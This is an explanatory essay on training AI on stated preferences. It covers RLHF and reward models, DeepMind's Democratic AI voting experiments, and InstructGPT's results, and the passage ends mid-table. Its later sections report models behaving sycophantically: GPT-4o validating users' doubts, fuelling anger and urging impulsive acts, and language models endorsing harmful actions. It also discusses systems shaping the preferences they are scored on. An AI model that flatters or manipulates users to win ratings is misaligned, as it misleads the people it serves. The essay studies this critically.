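# Training AI on stated preferences: whether it yields safe and fair policies

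## What stated preferences are and how an AI system learns from them

Training on stated preferences teaches an AI system what to do by asking people what they want. People vote, give ratings or pick the better of two options. A computer model learns to predict those answers, and developers then adjust the AI system until the model predicts that people would rate its behaviour highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, but it can be used for any system whose behaviour people can judge, including one that proposes economic rules.

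Suppose four people put money into a joint investment that earns a profit of $4,000, and they have to choose a rule for dividing it. They could split it equally, in proportion to the amount each person invested, or in proportion to the fraction of their own funds that each person invested.

| | Owned | Invested | Equal split | By amount | By fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $12,500 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $800 |
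| Ben | $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $200 |
| Clara | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $2,000 |
| David | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 |

The equal split is simple, payment by amount rewards whoever supplied the money, and payment by fraction takes account of the fact that Clara staked everything she had while Ben staked a tenth. Suppose the four ask for a proposal from an AI system trained to choose the rule that people will vote for. Is there reason to expect that rule to be safe and fair? DeepMind built a system of roughly this kind, and Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* that learning directly from votes may make unsafe or unfair policies less likely.

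A policy is "unsafe" here if it harms the people it affects, such as a rule that pays out the whole profit when the group still owes tax on it. A policy is "unfair" if it puts some of those people at a disadvantage that nobody can justify to them, such as a rule that gives Clara nothing only because the other three outvoted her.

Training AI on stated preferences is one answer to the problem of value alignment, which is how to get AI systems to act according to human values. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the word "values" is too imprecise to base a machine's design on, so many researchers work with preferences instead.

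A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat's rule: if the room is below 70°F, turn the heater on, and otherwise leave it off. A chatbot's policy has the same form on a much larger scale. The situation is the user's request, the action is a response, and the policy assigns a probability to every response the chatbot might give. A rule for sharing money is also a policy, since it turns a situation (what each person owned and invested) into an action (what each person gets). So "policy" covers both the rule an AI system follows and a rule it designs for people to live under.

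Anna can have three different preferences in one decision. A stated preference is what a person reports wanting, by vote, rating, comparison or written instruction. When the group discusses the profit, someone asks Anna which rule she favours, and she answers that they should split it equally. A revealed preference is what a person's choices with real consequences imply that they want. Later, Anna has to choose between two new funds that differ only in their sharing rule, and she joins the one that pays by amount, where she expects more money. A considered preference is what a person would want after getting the relevant information and reflecting on it. Anna has never learned that Clara put in all her savings. Suppose that, if she knew this and thought it over, she would want the profit to follow the fraction each person risked, even though that rule pays her only $800. Payment by fraction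 is then her considered preference.

Stated and revealed preferences sometimes overlap. A vote that determines how much money the voter takes home both reports a preference and is a choice with consequences. Considered preferences are harder to determine because nobody observes them directly, so someone has to estimate what Anna would conclude. A system that learns only from Anna's answer in the discussion has evidence for the equal split but none for the other two rules.

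### The training loop

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. A thermostat's designer can define the reward in advance, such as one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. But nobody can write a comparable formula for a kind or helpful reply, so in RLHF the reward comes from what people say they prefer.

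Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. They then train it on examples of good answers so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. According to Lambert, this step took about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, whose training became the pattern for later work.

Then they collect reports. In the simplest version, raters see a request with two responses and choose one; in others, they rank several responses or score each one. The raters usually follow instructions. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), developers ask them which output best meets a criterion such as being "helpful" or "unbiased", and the field calls these judgments preferences. This use of the word is looser than in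 Anna's case, because she was reporting how she wanted her own group to divide its money, while a rater is often paid to judge how well an answer would serve a stranger.

The next step is to train a reward model, which learns to predict people's stated preferences and whose predictions then serve as the training score. It is often a copy of the language model with its last stage changed so that it takes a request and a response and outputs a single number instead of text. Training pushes the score of the response the rater chose above that of the one the rater rejected. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons for 33,000 requests. Developers need a reward model because the last step requires scores for far more responses than raters could read.

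In that last step the language model answers a large set of requests (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model's internal parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Over many rounds the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. This can go too far. The reward model only approximates the raters, and its approximation is likely to be worst on responses unlike any they saw. So developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and what the algorithm maximises is roughly

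average score − λ × distance from the starting model

where "distance" measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same responses. A large λ holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it pursue the score. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model without repairing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a related worry: developers fit the reward model to comparisons but use it to steer a policy, and this mismatch may itself produce a worse policy than the comparisons would support.

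Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It addresses the same optimisation problem with fewer components, but it still depends on what raters report.

### From comparisons to scores

Something has to connect "the rater chose A" with a number for A. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

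P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

Suppose response A has a score of 2.4 and response B a score of 1.4. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training runs this calculation backwards. If raters chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the score gap that makes those results most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Raters rarely compare the same two responses that many times. The reward model finds scores that fit all the comparisons at once by picking up features that the chosen responses tend to share.

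The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, states more generally that comparisons between pairs can identify only differences in reward. This matters for safety because a response with a high score may be excellent or may only be the better of two bad ones, and comparisons alone do not establish the level at which a response becomes acceptable.

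The formula also assumes that each option has one score, the same for every rater. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as assuming a single true reward function that everyone's preferences reflect, with some noise. In the earlier example, the 73 choices out of 100 might come from raters who all lean mildly towards A and sometimes waver, or from 73 raters who firmly prefer A and 27 who just as firmly prefer B. The fitted gap is about 1 in both cases, and in the divided group the formula treats 27 sincere opinions as errors. Conitzer and colleagues argue that when raters differ in this way, fitting one score amounts to combining their preferences by an opaque or flawed method.

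The last assumption is that raters' mistakes are random around the common score. Raters misread, get tired and change their minds, but if the resulting mistakes are random, they tend to average out over many comparisons. More comparisons won't correct a bias that raters share. If most raters favour a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, more data will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score confidence highly. Tan and colleagues object to this whole family of models because decades of psychological research have found that people depart from their own best choices in systematic ways, for instance when the wording of a question sways them.

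Without separate evidence of raters' reliability, it's also impossible to tell from the percentages whether a rater is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one. Tan and colleagues give a more general version of the formula, in which a number β expresses how reliably people pick the option they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. With two options, the formula multiplies the score gap by β, so a gap of 1 with β = 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 0.5.

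### Human feedback among other training signals

In the four years since InstructGPT, developers have added other sources of reward to raters' comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, for example against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses the response on each criterion, and the results add up to a score.

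The large developers mix these in different proportions. In a May 2025 post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then runs reinforcement learning "with reward signals from a variety of sources". In its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. The card states that the later training aims to make the model behave in line with Claude's constitution, a written statement of values. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) also lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the model's training material.

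DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has moved furthest from the classic recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the conventional reward model, which learns to give a single score from extensive human annotation. Simple programs check the tasks that allow it. The language model itself judges the rest using rubrics, which the company reports needs only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek generally trains more than ten specialist models this way and then trains one final model to imitate them, so any human judgments that shaped the specialists reach the public product indirectly.

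These methods still train on stated preferences, but they change whose preferences are used. A rubric or a constitution states what its writers want. In one common version of the constitutional method, described by Conitzer and colleagues, an AI model receives some of the written principles along with two responses, and its estimate of which response is better becomes training data for a reward model. Training still relies on pairs and scores, but an AI model replaces the human raters, and a much smaller group of people sets the standard. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that even being able to verify an answer automatically does not settle what to reward, or by how much. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much weight raters' comparisons still carry in the leading chatbots because, as Lambert remarks, the most complex models come without full details of their training.

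## An AI system trained to win votes: the Democratic AI experiments

Democratic AI applies this kind of training to a rule for sharing money. The AI system designs a rule, four people play an investment game under it and under a rival rule, and then they vote for the one they would rather play under again. Unlike most chatbot raters, these voters had their own earnings at stake in the choice. Koster and colleagues recruited them online in the UK and the USA and paid each up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes.

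### The game

A game lasts ten rounds. At the start of each round, one player, the "head" player, receives 10 coins, and the other three, the "tail" players, each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. These endowments stay the same throughout the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a "referee" divides it among the four players.

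The learned rule competed against the three rules from the example of Anna and her partners, which are named after positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule is the equal split. The libertarian rule is payment by amount, so everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule is payment by fraction, which reflects the view that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with.

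Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The head player and one tail player contribute everything, another tail player contributes half, and the last contributes nothing. The fund takes in 16 coins and grows to 25.6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the fractions of endowment contributed (1, 1, 0.5 and 0) add up to 2.5, so each player who contributed everything receives 25.6/2.5, or 10.24 coins.

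| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 10 | 6.40 | 16.00 | 10.24 |
| Tail 1 | 4 | 4 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 10.24 |
| Tail 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.40 | 3.20 | 5.12 |
| Tail 3 | 4 | 0 | 6.40 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict egalitarianism, the third tail player, who gave nothing, ends the round with 10.4 coins, while the two who gave everything end it with 6.4. Each contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to its owner, so a player always ends the round with more by keeping it. In a preliminary experiment with 756 players, contributions under this rule fell over successive rounds. They rose under the libertarian rule, which removes the temptation to free-ride but leaves the head player with far more coins than the others.

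The problem with the liberal egalitarian rule is subtler because the head player can gain little, or even lose, by contributing. In the table, the head player gives up 10 coins to receive 10.24. If all four players contributed everything, each would receive 8.8 coins, leaving the head player 1.2 coins worse off than if they had kept their endowment. Head players in the experiments seem to have noticed this, since with unequal endowments their contributions stayed flat under this rule while tail players quickly learned to contribute. Head players also gave less when the others were poorer.

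A referee who wants votes has to redistribute, because three of the four voters are tail players, who gain from it. But the head player has the most to contribute and may stop if the rule takes too much.

### Training on predicted votes

Players had to work out the rules from their payouts. After ten practice rounds with an equal split, a group played ten rounds under referee A and ten under referee B, then voted between them. The votes set the odds in a lottery for which referee would run four final rounds for money, so a vote was also, to some extent, a revealed preference.

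Training an AI system on live groups would have been slow and very expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They trained neural networks to imitate what people did, using about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games. Each network received the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players and predicted how many coins one of them would contribute next.

The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout they received relative to their endowment. Koster and colleagues wrote this into a formula:

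P(vote for A) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.4 × (R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)))

R<sub>A</sub> is the player's payout divided by their endowment, summed over the ten rounds under rule A, and R<sub>B</sub> is the same sum under rule B. This is the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve again, with payouts in place of fitted scores. Suppose rule A pays a player 4 coins more than rule B over the game. For a tail player with an endowment of 4, the difference in R is 1 and the predicted chance of a vote for A is 80%. For the head player, the difference is 0.4 and the chance is 64%. The simulated tail players outnumber the head player, and their votes respond more strongly to the same sum of money.

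The AI system learned to maximise these predicted votes. It had no access to real votes during training, and the predictions depended on one number per player. The formula has no term for whether a voter thinks a rule is fair, understands it or cares what the others receive. It also leaves out the coins that players keep. A head player who contributes 10 coins and gets 8.8 back has a relative payout of 0.88 for that round, against 0 for one who keeps all ten, so contributing raises the predicted vote for the rule even though it leaves the player with fewer coins.

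Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the preprint of the study, checked how well the formula describes real voters, using the votes in the later experiments. Relative payout helped to predict votes whichever rival rule the AI's rule faced. When the rival was libertarian or liberal egalitarian, absolute payout mattered too, and people also leaned towards the AI's rule for reasons that payouts and contributions did not capture. After voting, players answered questions about the two referees. Their answer to which referee would make them individually better off was by far the best predictor of their vote, but their answers about fairness and the good of the group also predicted it. Some players may have been justifying a vote they had just cast. Even so, self-interest seems to have been the main reason for people's votes, but not the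 only one.

Once the players and voters were in place, Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the network that designed the rule. The network used the current round's endowments and contributions to set each player's share of the fund. They gave it no memory, so it could not penalise anyone for earlier rounds, and built it to treat the four seats alike.

The AI also needed an opponent, which the researchers chose by simulating elections among a family of rules with two adjustable settings. One setting determines how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than the others', and the other determines whether contributions are measured in coins or as fractions of the endowment. The family includes all three familiar rules, and liberal egalitarianism won the simulated elections.

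In each training step, Koster and colleagues then simulated 512 games under the current version of the AI's rule and 512 under liberal egalitarianism, added up the predicted votes, and adjusted the network to win more of them. After 10,000 steps, they froze the network and tested it on new participants. They used data from such tests to improve the simulated players and repeated the procedure until they had a final rule.

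### What people voted for

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
| Libertarian | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% (421 of 736) |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The AI's rule won every one of these contests overall. Its lead over liberal egalitarianism was the smallest, as one would expect from the simulated elections, and it was also uneven. Here is how the preprint breaks down the vote by endowment, with the shares that the simulated voters had given the AI's rule:

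| Endowments | Predicted share against liberal egalitarian | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

(The counts behind the last column add up to 1,768 votes, not 1,744, which would put the overall share at 53.8%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

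The published paper pools the two most unequal conditions, where the AI's rule got 47.4% of the vote, and reports no reliable difference between the rules. This is fair for the pooled figure, but the tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only whether the AI's rule had won more than half the vote, not whether it had lost. In the most unequal condition alone, the AI's rule got 43.5% of 372 votes, so most voters preferred the older rule. People in the same group share an experience and tend to vote alike, which makes this weaker evidence than 372 independent votes would be. Still, there is no sign that the system had found a better rule in this condition, where it would be most useful to know whether it had.

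The table also shows that the simulated votes predicted a narrow win everywhere, whereas the real results ranged from a clear minority to nearly two thirds. The predictions were much closer for votes against strict egalitarianism. The voting formula was good enough to produce a rule that people liked on average, but it did not predict which groups would like it.

### The learned rule

The AI's rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, since it paid people according to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment. A tail player with 4 coins had to contribute about 2 to get a worthwhile payout, and the head player about 5. Koster and colleagues describe the rule as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, because it compensates people who start with less but treats free riders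 harshly.

They conclude that people in this kind of dilemma prefer rules that penalise free riding. The votes are consistent with that, but the simulated voters cannot have had this preference, because their formula contains only their own payouts. A penalty for low contributions makes people contribute more, which increases the fund and the payouts. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether real voters liked the penalty itself or only the extra money.

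In groups where everyone starts with 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay exactly the same amounts, and there is no unequal start to correct. Yet the AI's rule had its largest lead over liberal egalitarianism in these groups, so its appeal there must have come from how it treated large and small contributions. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same team, suggests that the rule overpaid generous contributors and that this presumably helped people learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

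### Why the rule trained on rational players lost

If people simply try to earn as much as they can, a system could learn from artificial players that do the same, rather than from imitations of people. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second system on "rational" players. These players had access to the exact sharing rule and changed their contributions each round in whichever direction would raise their immediate return. The two systems' simulated players therefore contributed differently, but they voted by the same formula.

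With unequal endowments, the second system learned to pay the tail players and largely neglect the head player. This was a sensible way to win an election in which three of the four voters were tail players, but it failed with real people because the head player soon stopped contributing. The fund shrank, and the tail players lost out too. The rational head players in training had presumably kept contributing for longer than real ones did, since the rule could not have scored well otherwise. With equal endowments, there was no rich player to neglect, and the two learned rules did about equally well.

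This result bears on the claim that learning from votes leads to fairer policies. A system trained only to win votes did find a rule that sacrificed the minority to the majority, and voters rejected it. But the head player was protected by the power to withhold 10 coins a round that the others needed. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have had that protection, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

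The human referees made a different mistake. They were more reluctant than the AI to give the head player a low payout, and they did too little to reward tail players who gave generously from the little they had. Koster and colleagues had recruited 61 people who had already played the game, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Then 244 new players, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, played one game under a human referee and one under the AI's rule. The researchers delayed the AI's replies so that its speed would not give it an advantage. The comparison isn't quite even, because the human referees trained on three full games with simulated players and a short refresher, while the AI system had gone through about five million games under its own rule. Koster and colleagues reply that people also bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair divisions.

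### Starting without a voting formula

The researchers shaped the first system by writing the voting formula and choosing the opponent. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed both choices in *HCMD-zero*. Their system starts from a random sharing rule and runs against a copy of itself. A group plays two games, without knowing that both use the same rule, and votes for one of them.

Although the two candidates in the election are identical, the games turn out differently because people play differently each time, so the votes carry information about which outcomes people like. A model learns to predict the votes from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts, and the system adjusts its rule to produce more games of the preferred kind. Then a new group plays under the improved rule, and the cycle repeats.

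After seven cycles with 1,656 people, the system reached a rule similar to the first one, using about a quarter as much data. Since this vote model could account for what other players received, the similarity suggests that the first rule was not just an artefact of the hand-written formula. The rule also became stricter. In groups where the tail players had 8 coins, a head player who contributed nothing while the others contributed 2 coins received about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6.1% after the seventh.

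The evidence that people preferred the new rule is weaker. The rule won 54.3% of votes against liberal egalitarianism, with a reported p-value below 0.06, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold. Balaguer and colleagues also found that people's contributions and votes changed as the rule changed, so models fitted to early groups predicted later groups less accurately. A system that learns once from a fixed set of votes could become outdated as soon as people start living under its rule.

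Perhaps the most important limit, according to Balaguer and colleagues, is that the method is only viable where it is safe to collect data under unfinished policies. People have to experience a bad rule before their votes can improve it. This does little harm in a game for a few pounds, but could do serious harm in a tax system. The researchers suggest that designers may first have to exclude generally harmful rules. Someone would then have to decide which rules are harmful without the help of votes.

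### Maximising earnings instead of votes

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a system without votes, to maximise the total amount that players kept. Four players depended on a shared pool of 200 units. In each round the system allocated resources from the pool, and players decided how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200, and an empty pool could not recover.

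Equal allocation usually emptied the pool. Allocation in proportion to what players had last returned sustained the pool more often, but anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on and could not contribute again, so often only one player remained in the game. The AI system also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It divided resources more equally when the pool was full. In the first experiment, players earned about 150% more in total under the AI system than under the proportional rule, with less inequality.

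Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that imitates this behaviour by blending equal and proportional allocation. The weight on the equal part is (R/200)<sup>22</sup>, where R is the size of the pool. This weight is about 10% at 180 units and about half at 194, so the rule is nearly proportional until the pool is almost full. In the last direct comparison, players earned more in total under a retrained AI system than under the simple rule, but with more inequality. They rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and said more firmly that they would want to play under it again.

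So the policy that earned people the most was not the one they said they preferred. This may be a point in favour of asking people, since total earnings left out things they cared about, such as equality. But the two groups of players had received different instructions. Those under the simple rule read a description of how it worked, while those under the AI system read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible, a message the researchers had deliberately made less informative. The ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the rule. Unlike the votes of 2022, they also had no effect on what anyone played or earned next.

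### The researchers' own limits

Koster and colleagues insist that Democratic AI is a research method for finding promising policies and that their results do not support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They want elected representatives to decide whether to implement a policy. In the preprint, they add that people also choose the rival rules and inspect the finished one, and that human policymakers should have the last word on whether the rule that votes helped to find is safe and fair.

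Tacchetti and colleagues also write that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The players in these experiments never discussed the rules with one another.

The players also did not know who had made the rules. The screen showed a "referee A" and a "referee B", each with its own colour and symbol, but did not indicate that one was an AI system. Koster and colleagues concede that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which was which. They leave open whether people would trust an AI system to design such rules.

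## The argument for safer and fairer policies, and the evidence from language models

In the post that announced Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues wrote that learning directly from votes "may help ensure" that AI systems are less likely to learn unsafe or unfair policies. Oliver Hauser, an economist who worked on the study, repeated the claim in the University of Exeter's press release, *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, and added that the approach was "only a prototype". Both texts also mention that the learned rule mixes ideas from human thinkers. This makes the rule easier to recognise and check but doesn't make it fair, since human thinkers such as libertarians and strict egalitarians consider each other's rules unfair.

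"Less likely" is also a comparison, so the claim depends on the alternative. Training maximises a score, and when that score doesn't come from people's reports, it usually comes from a formula that researchers write or a measure of engagement, such as how long people use a product or how often they return to it.

When researchers write the formula that an AI system is trained to maximise, the system is rewarded only for what they thought to include. If the formula is a group's total profit, the system gets no reward for dividing that profit fairly. The researchers can add a term for equality, but then they have to decide how much profit a given amount of equality is worth. Koster and colleagues note that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population, and present voting as a way to relieve researchers of such choices.

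Engagement at least comes from the people who use the system, but it can be high even when they are unhappy with it. Someone who spends two hours arguing with a chatbot about a refund counts as highly engaged, and would probably give it a terrible rating. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, mentions a similar conflict. A business might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

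The case for asking people is strongest when those who answer also have to live with the result. Suppose Clara knows that her rent is due next week and that she couldn't pay it if a payout were delayed. No designer would think to put this into a formula, but she can vote against a rule that delays the payout. Reports can therefore count against harms that designers didn't foresee, as long as the people reporting notice them. A vote also gives people a say in the rules they live under, which many would value even if an expert could have chosen an equally good rule.

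The investment game gives this case some support. Koster and colleagues report that the learned rule struck a more favourable balance between the group's total earnings and equality than its rivals did, although its training score measured only predicted votes.

### Five premises

Suppose an AI system learns to propose the rule that Anna's group says it wants. The argument that this makes an unsafe or unfair rule less likely requires at least five premises.

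| Premise | How it could fail in Anna's group | Mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| People's reports match what they want. | Ben misreads a proposal and approves a rule that would cost him money. | Safety |
| They would still want it on reflection. | All four vote to pay out the whole profit because none of them knows about the tax. | Safety |
| The method of combining reports is fair. | Three of them vote to give Clara nothing. | Fairness |
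| People report sincerely. | Anna gives every rule but her favourite the lowest possible rating, so that her opinion counts for more. | Fairness |
| The system does not shape the wants it is scored on. | The system's messages convince all four that the tax is unimportant, and its ratings go up. | Safety |

When safety fails, people approve of something that harms them because they made a mistake, lacked information or came under the system's influence. Fairness can fail even if everyone knows exactly what they want. Three people who understand the tax and think carefully can still sincerely vote to give Clara nothing.

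The division isn't strict. Anna might support an unfair rule only because she doesn't know that Clara invested all her savings, and a majority can outvote the one person a rule would endanger. The last premise is especially important for safety because its failure hides the evidence of harm. If the system has changed what people want, their later reports will make it look better, whereas people who misread a rule may discover their mistake and vote differently next time.

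The investment game largely satisfied the sincerity premise because, as Koster and colleagues explain, the lottery between the two referees gave players no opportunity to vote strategically. The other premises are harder to guarantee. Even if all five hold, the argument covers only the people who report their preferences. A rule that suits all four investors might still deprive the tax office of money it is owed.

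### What preference training did to InstructGPT

Language models allow a more direct test of the conclusion, because researchers have measured how harmful and biased their answers are with and without preference training. In the standard early case, OpenAI compared InstructGPT with its starting model, GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. This comparison can show whether training on reports is better than no such training, but not whether it is better than training on a formula or on engagement.

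OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters after testing how well they recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness, toxicity and bias separately, and those results were much more mixed.

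InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer must contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model's answers are true. In their results, they call the improvements "small but significant". Both descriptions can be right, since doubling a low rate adds only a few percentage points. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

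Preference training made InstructGPT better at following instructions, so the toxicity of its output depended on what it was told to do. When the researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

That is roughly what OpenAI had asked its raters to reward. During training, raters prioritized helpfulness, even when a request might be harmful. OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The researchers therefore still had to choose an objective, even though they were collecting raters' reports. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model partly on their own preferences, since they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their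 questions about difficult cases.

Ouyang and colleagues tested for bias with pairs of sentences designed to expose stereotypes, measuring how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options, while a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. By this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it became more biased when told to be respectful. The measure is crude, because a model that firmly favours the sentence contradicting the stereotype also counts as biased. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the instructed model may simply have been more certain about everything.

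A more general reason why ratings did so little about bias may be that raters compare only two answers at a time, while this kind of bias shows up only across many. A rater has no reason to object to one story about a male engineer. The bias becomes visible only if the engineer is a man in 950 stories out of 1,000. Such ratings therefore contain little information about this kind of unfairness, even when the raters are conscientious.

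Later work also found uneven results. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how training on general-purpose preference data affects a model's toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. They concluded that such training does not automatically make a model more trustworthy and often makes it less so.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

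InstructGPT's paid raters judged answers to other people's requests. Ratings from users judging answers to their own requests might produce better results, because those users are the people affected. In April 2025, OpenAI gave such ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

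OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

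The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about the release. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, either of which may have contributed. But there is little doubt that the company had favourable user ratings and unfavourable expert opinions when it decided to release the update, and that the experts were more accurate.

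In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may still have been right about what they liked. A flattering answer may be pleasant to read but lead to a bad decision the next day, when the rating is already in the data.

### Do people rate harmful advice more highly?

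The withdrawn update was an accident, so we can't use it to establish how sycophantic answers affect people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this experimentally in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, then tested how such endorsement affected people.

For the first part, the researchers used three sets of material. On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48% higher (apparently in percentage points). Another 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The last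 set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

These rates leave out answers that took no explicit position. For the median model, 885 answers to the requests for advice and 1,432 answers to the harmful statements took one, fewer than a third in each case. The 47% therefore means that when a model clearly took a side on a harmful action, it took the user's side nearly half the time, not that it endorsed nearly half of all the harmful actions. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still endorsed actions much more often than people did even with the other answers included.

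The preprint also dates the tests to between March and August 2025. The researchers used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the model's tendency to side with users can't have come from that update.

The second part was three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

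| Difference after an endorsing reply | Imagined dilemma, 804 people | Imagined dilemma, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
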